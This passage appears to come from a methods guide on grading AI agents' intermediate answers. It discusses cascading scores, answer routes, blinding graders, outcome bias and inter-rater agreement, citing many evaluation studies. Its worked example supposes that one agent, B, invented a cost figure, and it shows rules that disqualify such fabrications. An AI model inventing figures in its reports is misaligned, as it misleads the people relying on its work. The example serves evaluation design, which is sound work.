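*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compares similar rules on agents that build data pipelines, in which some tables feed into others. The Component Score tests each part of the pipeline alone, using correct inputs. The Cascading Failure Score gives a part no credit if anything it depends on is wrong. GPT-5 scored 62 on the first measure and 31 on the second, while Qwen3-8B scored 15 and 1.3. GPT-5's score was about four times Qwen3-8B's on the first measure and more than twenty times on the second.

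All seven models kept the same order, so a reversal like the one between C and D is possible but not expected. It is most likely when two agents have similar scores and make mistakes in different places. Correct inputs are also easier to supply to a program than to a written answer. Here, the manager would have to give C the correct figure for last year's use and run it again.

Some evaluators are stricter still. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a test for research agents, gives a conclusion credit only if every conclusion it rests on is also right:

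sⱼ = aⱼ × Π sₖ

Here aⱼ is 1 if conclusion j is correct and 0 if not, and the product runs over the conclusions that j depends on. *Interlock* (2026) multiplies credit along dependencies in the same way. Multiplying credit gives a different result from ordinary strict scoring when errors cancel. If B leaves delivery out of both prices, for example, strict scoring still gives B credit for the payback period, but the *Mr.LHDR* rule does not. That rule suits an evaluator who wants to know how many correct answers also rest on correct answers.

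### When follow-through credit goes too far

Evaluators disagree about how to score an agent that carries out a step correctly but on the wrong item. Rosset and colleagues describe a task that asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. Their rubric deducted points for the choice but still gave credit for finding Timberlake's net worth.

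*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a set of web-research tasks, has a rule that would give no credit for the second part. Its example is finding a particular paper and then the first author's email address. If the agent finds the wrong paper, scoring stops, because the wrong person's address is useless. Both rules are reasonable, because Rosset and colleagues were scoring how well the agent worked, while *Mind2Web 2* scores what the user receives.

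Annotation guidelines differ in the same way. *AgentProcessBench* marks every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects it, partly to make labels more consistent. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, a later step that merely repeats an error can still count as correct, but a step that uses the error to reach a conclusion counts as wrong and gets the original error's category. For example, if a model reports a dog barking when there is no bark in the recording and bases its answer on that, annotators label the answer step as a hallucinated sound rather than a reasoning error.

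After some errors, no later step deserves credit. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that set up the wrong graph and then applied a valid theorem to it. The theorem was meaningless there, so the solution deserved zero, but a language model that added up credit for each rubric item separately graded it too generously. In an electromagnetism example from *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a wrong substitution as a minor slip, carried the error forward and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1 because they thought the substitution invalidated the later calculation.

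When an earlier answer is wrong, graders can check whether the later question still requires the same work. Multiplying 20,000 by 1.1 is as hard as multiplying 24,000 by 1.1, so C has shown it can do that part. But if B's wrong prices imply that changing supplier saves nothing, B can answer the payback question with "never" and skip the calculation. Likewise, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) treats some criteria as prerequisites for others. For example, a response may need to state the evidence correctly before it can earn credit for using it with nuance.

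Follow-through credit should also stop when an agent ignores an obvious warning. If B misreads the current price as $45.00, the change will seem to pay for itself almost immediately. A competent buyer would go back to the invoices. For the payback question, the rubric could say:

> An answer gets full credit if the period follows from the agent's own prices and switching cost. It gets no credit if those figures make a calculation unnecessary, or if the result is so implausible that a careful buyer would have checked the figures.

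"Implausible" leaves some room for judgement. The manager can reduce it by stating which values count as implausible, such as anything under a week or over ten years.

### More than one right answer

A fixed answer key can penalise an agent for making a different but reasonable choice. For example, the firm's current price could be the average over the last year or the price on the latest invoice, which will differ if prices have risen.

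Lei and colleagues deal with this in DAComp's data-analysis tasks by listing several valid routes to each part of an answer. Each route has its own scoring items. The grader finds the route that best matches the agent's work and applies only those items. The average task has about six parts and 13 routes in total.

One task asks how well a company has penetrated different regional markets. An agent can measure this by sales or by number of orders. If it uses sales, it earns 1 point for defining and calculating the measure, 2 for matching reference values such as 29.72% for consumers in the West, and 1 for drawing at least three valid conclusions. An agent that counts orders doesn't lose points for not matching the sales figures.

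Lei and colleagues checked their lists for missing routes by sampling outputs from five language models, and found that the lists covered every approach in those outputs. This is a good check, but it means looking at runs before the rubric is final, so an evaluator comparing A and B should use trial runs from other agents. The rubric should also include a rule for unforeseen routes. For their open-ended design tasks, Lei and colleagues let the grader judge such a route on its merits but cap its score at the maximum for the listed ones.

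*Mind2Web 2* checks only whether an answer meets the requirements, so its rubrics don't have to list the routes to it. Each rubric is a tree, with 50 nodes on average and 603 in the largest. The lowest nodes are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a wardrobe meets one of the user's conditions, and their scores pass up the tree to give a score for the whole task. This works well when many answers could satisfy the same conditions. It is less useful for the current price, where the right number depends on the method the agent chooses.

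### Combining the scores

Once every answer has a score, the manager may want a single total. Suppose A and B get these correctness scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, on the five supplier questions:

A: 1.0, 1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0

B: 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8

A's weak answer is the one about delivery. Suppose also that B made up its figure for the cost of changing supplier, and the figure happened to be close to the true cost.

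| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum, with delivery counting three times | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Mean, but zero for any invented figure | 0.84 | 0 |

The mean score suits a manager who will use each answer separately and can tolerate an occasional bad one. The minimum score suits a decision that any bad answer could ruin, but it depends on one score, so a single harsh grader can change the result.

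Weights let the manager set which questions matter most, and this choice can change the score substantially. In the AirAsia example, Rosset and colleagues gave 7 of the 13 points to finding out whether flights existed and 4 to the price of the seat. If those two weights were swapped and the agent earned the same proportion of points on each criterion, its score would fall from 0.77 to about 0.60.

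Disqualification makes sense for faults that no amount of good work can offset, but it can easily dominate a comparison, as it did in Cao and colleagues' customer-service results. *Interlock* uses a milder version, in which failing an essential criterion reduces the score for its group of criteria to zero but doesn't affect the other groups.

*Mind2Web 2* combines disqualification with averaging. It divides the checks under each node into critical and non-critical ones:

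- if any critical check scores below 1, the node scores 0;
- if all critical checks pass, the node scores the mean of its non-critical checks;
- if all critical checks pass and there are no others, the node scores 1.

In one task, an agent must choose five pieces of furniture within a budget, and the budget is critical. Three suitable pieces within the budget score 0.6, and five suitable pieces over the budget score 0. Passing the budget check adds nothing to the average, because otherwise an agent could earn points for staying within the budget without finding any furniture.

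Ranking agents by average partial score can give a different order from ranking them by the number of perfect scores. In tests of 2025 systems on *Mind2Web 2*, Perplexity Deep Research scored slightly higher on average than Grok DeepSearch (0.42 against 0.40), but Grok completed more tasks perfectly (18% against 15%). Both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so neither system was clearly ahead on either measure.

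### How much the choice of questions matters

The manager chose these five sub-questions, but another manager might have asked about steel quality or payment terms. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices affect a ranking. They graded reports by ten research agents using 921 analytical questions collected from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. The grades measured whether each agent's final report contained the required analysis, not whether the analysis was correct.

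They then recalculated the rankings using only the questions that a single expert report had addressed for each type of research, about half of the total. The overall leader changed in 24% of 200 random draws, compared with 7% when they removed the same number of questions at random. So the leader depended on which questions remained, as well as how many. When they combined the questions from three expert reports for each type, the leader never changed.

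Results on single tasks were much less stable. Keeping only the questions from the expert report behind each task changed the leading agent on 50% of tasks. Removing the same number of questions at random changed it on 45%, so most of this instability came from having fewer questions. Wang and colleagues reused the same judgements throughout, so none of it came from regrading.

The top two agents overall, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, scored 59.5 and 57.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. A leader with a larger margin would presumably have lost first place less often. Changing the weights had less effect. Claude stayed first under five alternative schemes that kept both common and less common questions, but GLM led when only the common ones counted.

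The manager can reduce this problem by asking several experienced buyers to list sub-questions independently and combining their lists. Recalculating the scores with each question left out in turn is also worth doing before announcing a winner. In the example above, A's mean score is 0.84 and B's is 0.80. Leaving out any one of A's four perfect answers lowers A's mean to 0.80, level with B's.

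## What should graders not be shown?

Even a detailed rubric leaves some decisions to the grader, such as whether one old invoice is good enough evidence for a price. Knowing which agent gave the price, how good its other answers were or whether the firm saved money in the end can influence that decision. But graders need the question, the answer and enough of the firm's files to check the answer. For anything else, the manager has to weigh how much graders need it against how much it could sway the scores.

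### The agent's name

A model's reputation can affect what people think of it even after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models. Each person first read a page about a model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read about the model they were about to use, another third about a stronger model, and the rest about a weaker one. They then used their model to create an image, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

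Before using the models, people who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a weaker one rated it 4.79. On a five-point scale for usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96. Using the models narrowed these gaps but did not close them, even though the people with high expectations had, on average, used worse models. The evidence for the gap after use is weaker, because the main results include a significance test only for the gap before use.

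These were users' impressions of a whole model, so the study doesn't show that a name changes the grade for a particular answer. When Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 score the participants' work, the scores depended on which model the participants had really used. The description had changed people's opinions of the model, but it made no significant difference to these scores.

A human test in *Inside the Unfair Judge* by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) seems to point the other way. The paper is mainly about language models as judges, but it also tests whether people react to markers that carry no information about an answer's content. The researchers added markers to answers, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, that an extremist had written it or that nobody had checked it. For each of four kinds of marker, three annotators from a computer science department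 compared 250 marked answers with the unmarked originals on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), where 3 meant equally good.

The average ratings were all between 2.96 and 3.04. An equivalence test showed that they were within 0.30 points of 3, so the markers had little or no effect.

Both findings can be true. The annotators had two copies of the same text and could see that only the marker differed, so 3 was the obvious rating. Morabito and colleagues' participants had only one model and nothing to compare it with. Grading A and B differs from both cases because the answers themselves differ, and a grader's opinion of the agents can affect which differences seem important.

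The human test also left out model names, the marker that matters most here. Xu and colleagues put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer only when language models were the judges. They also don't report whether the pairs in the human test mixed flattering and unflattering markers. If so, opposite effects could have cancelled out in the averages.

A more direct test would give two groups of graders the same answers with the agents' names swapped. For an ordinary comparison, the manager can just remove the names, which takes almost no effort. Each answer should have its own random code, because graders who see the labels "Agent 1" and "Agent 2" throughout will form an opinion of each agent as they go along.

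### Style, length and citations

Removing a model's name doesn't help much if graders recognise its writing. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this problem by using software that displayed all answers in the same format. They had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, and three general-purpose models. The questions were ones that other physicians had asked OpenEvidence.

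Citations were harder to handle because each system tends to choose and present its sources in its own way. The researchers therefore assigned about a third of the physicians to see citations and based their main analysis on the others, who saw only the text. They also hid the systems' names from the statistician until the analysis was finished, to prevent choices that would favour one system.

OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria in the main analysis, and showing the citations made little difference. But OpenEvidence also ran the survey, following a plan it had agreed with the researchers, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an account. This may be because some account holders recognised its style, or because people who use the tool value the kind of answer it gives.

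The physicians had to say which answer had better sources even though they could not see the citations. OpenEvidence had its biggest advantage on this criterion, where its wins exceeded its losses by 38.8 percentage points, compared with 24.7 points for accuracy. The physicians may have relied on guidelines that the text mentioned by name, or assumed that an answer they liked was also well sourced. An evaluator who hides the sources should probably drop this criterion as well.

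The manager has an easier problem because A and B work from the same invoices and contracts. Graders can learn little from an invoice citation about which agent wrote the answer, if someone puts all the citations into one style, such as "invoice, 14 March".

Length is harder to hide. In the study by Feng and colleagues, every system won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this isn't necessarily a bias. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last on every criterion, but it is hard to say how much its brevity contributed. Cutting long answers before grading would remove content, so it is better to give both agents the same word limit before they start.

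### The final result

A grader who knows that the firm took B's advice and saved a lot of money may find B's answer about delivery times more sensible, even if B never opened the delivery records.

Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides that a 55-year-old man should have a heart operation. It would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students read two versions of this case, separated by other cases, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died.

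The physician knew the same things in both versions, but the students rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, even though the instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven had still given higher ratings after good outcomes.

In another experiment, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel determines whether he wins. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The students may have taken a death as a sign that the physician had missed something, but this result makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

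In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. In some versions the patient made the decision instead of the physician.

| Study | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
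| Aiyer and colleagues | physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gaps are larger in the newer study, possibly because many students in the original study remembered the rating they had given the matching case and repeated it. Neither study included people who read the case without an outcome, so we don't know whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

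Telling graders to ignore the outcome is probably not enough. In the newer study, 44 people said the outcome should not count, yet they still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. The group is too small for a precise estimate, but the difference is consistent with what the seven students did.

These experiments were about medical decisions and gambles, and neither paper tested people who grade agents' trajectories. The nearest evidence is the experiment by He and colleagues, which had no human graders. In it, a language model attributed failures to later steps when its input included them. Outcome bias could be weaker when graders check a price against an invoice than when they judge whether an agent looked at enough evidence.

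Baron and Hershey point out that the outcome can be reasonable evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A grader who sees only "$4.00 per fitting" and later learns that the expected savings never appeared has some reason to doubt the price. But the manager can give graders the invoices, which are much better evidence about the price than the firm's profits a year later.

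The answer key may cause a similar problem. If an agent copies a misprinted price from the only invoice on file, a grader who already knows the correct price may find it hard to give the agent full marks for its use of evidence. If outcome bias works here as it does with operations, graders should score the use of evidence before they see the correct price.

### The agent's other answers

A grader's impression of one quality can also affect their ratings of others, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. A grader who has just read A's excellent answer about exit fees may score its vague answer about delivery too high. A's five scores would then differ less than the quality of its five answers, and the manager would lose much of the benefit of grading them separately.

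The physicians who preferred OpenEvidence's unseen sources may have shown a halo effect, but Feng and colleagues did not design their study to detect one. A simple test would have one group of graders score all five of A's answers together and another group score the same answers mixed with those of other agents. If the scores for A's answers are more alike in the first group, the graders' overall impression of A is probably influencing their scores.

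To reduce the problem, the manager can sort the answers by sub-question. A grader might score every answer about the current price, from both agents and all the tasks, before moving on to the new supplier's price. With enough graders, no one has to see more than one of A's answers to the same task. Sorting can also make the scoring more consistent, since graders apply one set of criteria at a time.

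The payback question is an exception, because follow-through scoring requires the grader to see B's two prices and its estimate of the switching cost. The grader doesn't need B's explanations of those figures or the scores they received. A short line will do:

> B's earlier figures: current price $4.00, new price $3.40, switching cost $6,000.

In practice, the answer's random code would replace the letter B. Some graders will notice that both prices are too low because they leave out delivery, so this doesn't hide the earlier mistakes completely. The manager could hide them by giving the grader only the payback period that a spreadsheet calculates from B's figures, but then the grader couldn't tell whether those figures were implausible.

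### The order of the answers

Graders may be stricter at the start of a session than at the end, or may judge the second answer in a pair by the standard of the first. Many students in Baron and Hershey's study deliberately repeated their earlier ratings, which shows that memory of one item can affect the rating of the next. It is unclear how large such effects are when people grade agents' answers, but the manager can protect the comparison without knowing their size.

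Feng and colleagues decided at random which answer appeared on the left. With more than a thousand comparisons, each system probably appeared on each side about equally often. An uneven split is more likely in a small study. If the manager tosses a coin for each of 20 pairs, there is about a 12% chance that one of the agents will be shown first at least 14 times. If graders give the first answer 0.2 points more than it deserves, an agent shown first 14 times out of 20 gains an unearned lead of 0.08 points.

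The manager can avoid this by putting A first in ten of the pairs, chosen at random. A second grader can see the same pairs with A and B swapped. Comparing the two graders' scores gives a rough idea of whether order mattered, although some of the difference will be due to the graders themselves.

### A procedure for the manager

The following procedure puts these precautions together. It needs one person who prepares the answers and does not grade them, here called the coordinator.

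1. Before the runs, the manager gives both agents the same short form for each sub-question. It asks for the answer, the sources, any calculation and any doubts, and it sets a word limit.
2. The coordinator removes the agents' names and any remarks that identify them, puts the citations into one style and gives every answer a random code. Only the coordinator keeps the list that links codes to agents.
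3. The coordinator sorts the answers by sub-question and mixes the agents and tasks within each batch. Each agent comes first equally often.
4. Graders see the question, one agent's answer and the relevant files. For a question that depends on earlier ones, they also see the agent's earlier figures. They see nothing that the agent did later.
5. Graders score the use of evidence and the completeness of the answer. They then receive the correct answer and score correctness. They cannot go back and change the first two scores.
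6. Other people grade the final summaries. If there aren't enough graders for this, the same people can do it after they have submitted all their scores for the intermediate answers.
7. Graders guess which agent wrote each answer, say how sure they are and give their reason.
8. The analyst calculates the results with the agents still under code names, and learns which is which only after deciding what to exclude.

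In step 4, graders score one answer at a time, unlike in the pairwise designs described above. If the manager prefers pairs, graders can see two answers to the same question side by side, with the same restrictions.

Step 6 protects the intermediate scores from bias better than the summary scores, because someone who has just graded B's five answers may recognise B's summary and already have an opinion of B. If the manager intends to claim that the summaries are equally good but the answers are not, using separate graders for the answers and the summaries is worth the extra cost.

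A small team may not be able to do all of this. Hiding the names and the final results is a sensible place to start, because it takes only a few minutes and the evidence for outcome bias is the strongest in this section. Mixing the answers takes a little more work. Editing them takes the most work and is the one step that can do damage.

### Could the graders tell?

Researchers often describe how they blinded their graders without checking whether it worked. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI systems on 50 questions about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers removed the systems' names and formatting and put every answer in the same font and layout. Three specialists graded the answers, and none reported recognising or suspecting which system had written an answer.

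That is only mildly reassuring, because the paper describes no test in which the specialists had to guess where an answer came from, and people may not bother to report a suspicion. The best-rated system came from HopeAI, a company listed among the authors' affiliations. The system pools results from clinical trials, so a specialist might recognise its answers by their content, whatever the font. The description of the method also contains at least one mistake, since it dates all the answers to June 2024 but gives September 2024 as the release date of one of the models.

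A guessing test is easy to add. Suppose graders guess which answer in each of 100 pairs came from A. With no clues, they would get about 50 right, and the chance of getting at least 61 right would be under 2%. This threshold is only approximate if each grader makes many guesses, because one person's guesses tend to be based on the same idea.

However, a high score doesn't prove that something revealed which agent wrote which answer. Suppose A's answer is better in 70 of the pairs, and graders expect A, the expensive new agent, to be better. If they always guessed that the better answer was A's, they would be right 70 times, even with perfect blinding.

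The manager can look separately at the pairs in which the grader gave both answers the same score. Quality is little help in guessing which agent wrote which of those answers, so a rate of correct guesses well above half suggests that the style was recognisable. The graders' reasons can also show whether they relied on style rather than on quality, such as "it checked more invoices". If a grader writes "it always starts with a one-line verdict", the coordinator missed a stylistic clue.

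A low score at guessing which agent wrote an answer can also be misleading. Graders who have never used either agent can't identify one by its style, but they may still notice that one agent often uses numbered lists and form an opinion of it. To test for this, the coordinator can show them two answers to different questions and ask whether the same agent wrote both.

If graders can tell the agents apart, the scores still have some value. The manager can check whether A's lead also appears on the most factual criteria. A lead that appears only on criteria such as "well supported" is more suspect.

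### When a common format hides a difference

The main objection to this editing is that it can remove the differences the manager is looking for. Suppose A writes "$4.50 with delivery, from the March to May invoices" and B writes "about $4.50, but I found only one invoice". If the coordinator changes both to "The firm pays $4.50 per fitting", graders can no longer see that A had better evidence or that B was honest about finding only one invoice.

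A common format can also favour one side. In *DeepER-Med*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared their medical research agent with three commercial ones on 100 questions. They put all the outputs into one template that followed their agent's existing format, with a short answer, a report that cites a source for every substantive claim and a list of references.

The graders did not see which system had produced which answer. They named DeepER-Med's answer the best, or one of the best, on 60 questions, compared with 43 for the strongest competitor. One fault they found in weaker answers was missing citations, which are easy to notice in a template that requires a citation for every claim. The criticism may be fair, because citations matter in medicine, but a format that belonged to none of the four systems would have made the result more convincing. The graders were also co-authors who had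 written the questions, and some of them may have known what DeepER-Med's answers tended to look like.

Light editing seems fairly safe on average. In a second human test, Xu and colleagues had a language model make small changes to the length or tone of 500 answers. Graduate students compared the edited versions with the originals. The average ratings for overall quality were 2.94 and 2.97, where 3 meant no difference.

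Still, the students marked the edited answer as worse in 6.3% of ratings for length and 5.2% for tone. Edits that make answers worse could bias a comparison of two agents if they mostly affected one agent's answers. Rewriting a long report to fit a template is also a much bigger change than adding or cutting a few phrases.

The safest rule is to edit only what the graders won't score. A program can remove names, fonts and headings without changing any sentences. Paraphrasing is riskier, particularly by a language model, which may correct an error or leave out a doubt the agent expressed. The procedure therefore has the agents fill in a form themselves. However, the form reminds them to name their sources, which they might otherwise forget to do. If the manager cares whether agents remember this unprompted, the form should have only a single box for the answer.

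The manager can also test the editing before relying on it. The coordinator makes faulty copies of some practice answers, for instance by deleting a warning or changing a source. Both versions then go through the same editing. If graders could tell the sound answers from the faulty ones before the editing but not after, the editing has removed too much.

As another check, separate graders can score a sample of the real answers in their original form. If A's lead is much larger there, either the editing hid a real advantage or A's style impressed the graders. Reading the answers whose scores changed the most will often show which. If A lost points because the editing cut its list of invoices, the coordinator should put the list back. If A lost points because the editing removed its tables, the manager has to decide whether tables are part of what the firm is paying for. If they are, graders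 can score presentation separately, using the original layout, after they have scored everything else.

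## How well do human and machine graders agree about steps?

Blinding keeps graders from favouring an agent, but two impartial graders can still score the same answer differently. If one gives B's answer about delivery 2 points and the other gives it 0, the manager can't tell what score the answer deserves. How often graders disagree depends on what they are judging, and some common ways of reporting agreement make disagreement look rarer than it is.

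### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders each accept or reject the same 100 answers:

| | Grader 2 accepts | Grader 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 accepts | 90 | 4 |
| Grader 1 rejects | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers, which sounds excellent. But each grader accepts 94 of the 100. Two people who accepted 94% of answers at random, without reading them, would agree 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders fill:

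κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. If the graders had instead both accepted 46 answers, both rejected 46 and disagreed on the other 8, with each accepting 4, they would still agree on 92%. But expected agreement would fall to 50%, and kappa would rise to 0.84.

The low kappa in the table points to a real weakness. Of the 10 answers that at least one grader rejected, the graders agreed on only 2, so they would give little help to a manager who wanted to find B's bad answers. But kappa can be low either because the graders are careless or because nearly all the answers are good, so it's best to report the raw counts as well.

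Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for any number of graders. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists, three per paper, answer questions about 24 papers on whether a certain virus causes breast cancer. The specialists reached "consensus" on 92% of 336 multiple-choice judgements, yet alpha was only 0.34. The researchers decided that alpha misrepresented their data and designed their own measures.

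Lopsided answers may explain part of the gap, as in the table above. But "consensus" also meant only that at least two of the three experts agreed. That always happens on a yes-or-no question, and with four equally likely options, it would happen 62.5% of the time if all three guessed. The quartiles in the paper imply that any two experts gave the same answer on between 64% and 81% of questions, well below 92%.

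The three experts each gave a different answer on 26 questions. These questions called for judgement, such as whether a sample was large enough or whether the findings applied to African populations. A rubric criterion like "the agent used good enough evidence" is likely to cause similar disagreement.

### Outcomes and process

Rosset and colleagues measured how well human annotators agreed on the outcome and the process of web-agent runs. An outside company, Browserbase, supplied the annotators, who first practised on ten runs with known answers. Two annotators then judged each run independently. They saw the task, the unscored rubric and the run, but not the automatic grader's verdict. The figures below cover 103 runs.

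| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: success or failure | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process: success or failure | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process: rubric score of at least 0.8 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

Two annotators' process scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.21 on average and correlated at 0.62. The cut-off at 0.8 creates some of the disagreement in the last row, since scores of 0.78 and 0.82 count as opposite verdicts.

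Rosset and colleagues say the gap between kappas of 0.57 and 0.45 confirms that judging process is more subjective than judging outcomes. That is plausible, but "confirms" is too strong because, by a rough calculation, the gap is only about as large as its standard error with 103 runs.

The annotators also had to assess whole runs from screenshots. Graders should agree more when checking a stated price against three invoices, but they may not when deciding whether an agent searched long enough.

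Step scores may be noisier than a score for the final recommendation, but grading five intermediate answers gives the manager five scores per run instead of one. If the graders' errors are independent, averaging the five scores cuts the error by more than half. Averaging one grader's scores doesn't help if that grader is harsh on B throughout, which is another reason to spread an agent's answers among several people.

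### Graders who see the machine's verdict

In a second stage, the annotators saw the automatic grader's verdicts and could change their own. They changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure in line with the grader. Agreement between annotators rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Rosset and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement. Kappa fell because it corrects for chance agreement, which rose from about 53% to 63% as more verdicts became failures.

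Some of the changes were clearly corrections. One annotator at first trusted an agent searching for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because it had set the right filters, but the machine grader identified a cheaper car in the same results. In other cases, the annotators may simply have deferred to the machine grader.

The paper's main claim is that its automatic grader agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. For outcomes, the evidence is a kappa of 0.58, calculated from labels annotators gave after seeing the machine's verdict. With the labels they gave beforehand, the machine's kappa is 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two people. The claim is better supported for process, where the machine's kappa with the earlier labels is 0.43. Evaluators testing a machine grader should collect human scores before showing annotators its verdicts, and leave those scores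 unchanged.

### Overall preferences and separate criteria

The decision graders are asked to make also affects how useful their judgements are. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for agents that write reports on computer-science questions. A language model scores each report for coverage, relevance and two aspects of its citations. Five experts, four of them with PhDs, read three reports on the same question and ranked them gold, silver and bronze, with ties allowed.

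Two experts ranked each set of reports, and they agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. Either report could win or the two could tie, so guessing would produce agreement on about a third of pairs if all three results were equally likely. Measured against that chance rate, 55.0% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.33.

In many of the disagreements, one grader chose a tie and the other had a preference. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for these cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. Half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%, so the 82.9% may come from giving full credit.

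The experts also weighed criteria differently when forming an overall preference. One expert's medals mostly followed that person's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims.

In two more experiments, experts rated each criterion separately before awarding medals. "Near experts" picked questions close to their field, and "deep experts" wrote their own questions on topics they knew very well. The table shows how often the machine's scores agreed with theirs.

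| Machine score | Compared with | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | overall preference | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| Coverage | experts' coverage ratings | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | overall preference | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| Relevance | experts' relevance ratings | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Overall | overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Overall | average of experts' ratings | 66.7% | 58.7% |

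The machine's coverage scores matched people's judgements of coverage much better than they matched overall preferences. If tested only against overall preferences, the scores would have seemed nearly worthless. So a manager who wants to check a machine's scores for "support by evidence" needs people to score that same quality.

Only one expert rated each set of reports, so the experiments don't show whether experts agree more with one another when they rate criteria separately. Rating the criteria separately and awarding medals took about 90 minutes per set, compared with 45–50 minutes for the medals alone.

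Hwang and colleagues infer that a language model judges more like a general researcher than like a specialist, since it agreed less with the deep experts overall. The evidence is thin because the two groups made only 60 and 75 comparisons and answered different questions, and one of the agents had changed between the experiments. On relevance, the model agreed more with the deep experts.

In a follow-up, experts saw the machine's reasons for relevance judgments that differed from their own. Near experts switched to the machine's answer more often than deep experts, who were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion. So the manager would probably want graders who have bought steel fittings before, particularly if they might see a machine's comments.

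The experts and the machine had also been checking citations for different claims. When Hwang and colleagues gave both the same claims, the experts and the machine agreed 69% of the time on whether claims were fully supported and 75% of the time on whether citations were relevant. Fixing the sub-questions in advance likewise gives human and machine graders the same items to judge.

### Can a language model do the grading?

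Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, report much closer agreement between a machine and people. ClawTrack is a set of 320 agent tasks in which a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scores every turn of a run. A turn is one round of thinking, acting and reading the result. The score is

s = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

where g is how well the turn serves the goal, e is efficiency, i is use of information and v is checking of results. If g is 0, the turn scores 0, however efficient it was.

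Every task has its own rubric, with concrete descriptions of each score level. In a task about reconciling sales records, for example, an agent gets high marks for efficiency if it reads all three files in one call and low marks if it keeps rewriting its code from scratch.

To check the machine's scores, three professionals graded 50 turns from 25 tasks using the same rubrics. Across the four qualities, the machine's scores had a correlation of 0.912 with the average of the professionals' scores, and a kappa of 0.851. Kappa among the professionals was 0.874.

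This doesn't quite show that the machine grades as well as one of the people, because the average of three people's grades is steadier than any one person's and so easier to agree with. The paper also reports the same figure, 0.874, for a different group, the experts who wrote the first rubrics, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

Claude Opus 4.8 also drafted most of the rubrics, using human examples from 40 tasks. The result therefore shows that people and the machine apply these rubrics in much the same way, but not that the rubrics reward good work. It is still encouraging for intermediate answers, because graders seem to agree far better when they judge one short piece of work against specific descriptions than when they judge an entire run.

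Three other language models graded the same runs, and the average correlation between pairs of the four models was 0.81. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistakes. Kokkas and colleagues found that four language models agreed with one another more than the experts did.

Kokkas and colleagues also describe two of those models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, as indistinguishable from the experts. They added a model to each group of three experts and tested whether agreement within the group changed significantly. But half of the six pairs in the enlarged group were still pairs of experts, which makes any difference between the model and the experts harder to detect. A non-significant change across 24 papers is also not evidence that the two are equivalent.

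Gemini 2.5 Pro gave papers higher ratings than the experts did. This would distort a comparison of A and B only if the difference were larger for one of them.

### Noticing one small fault

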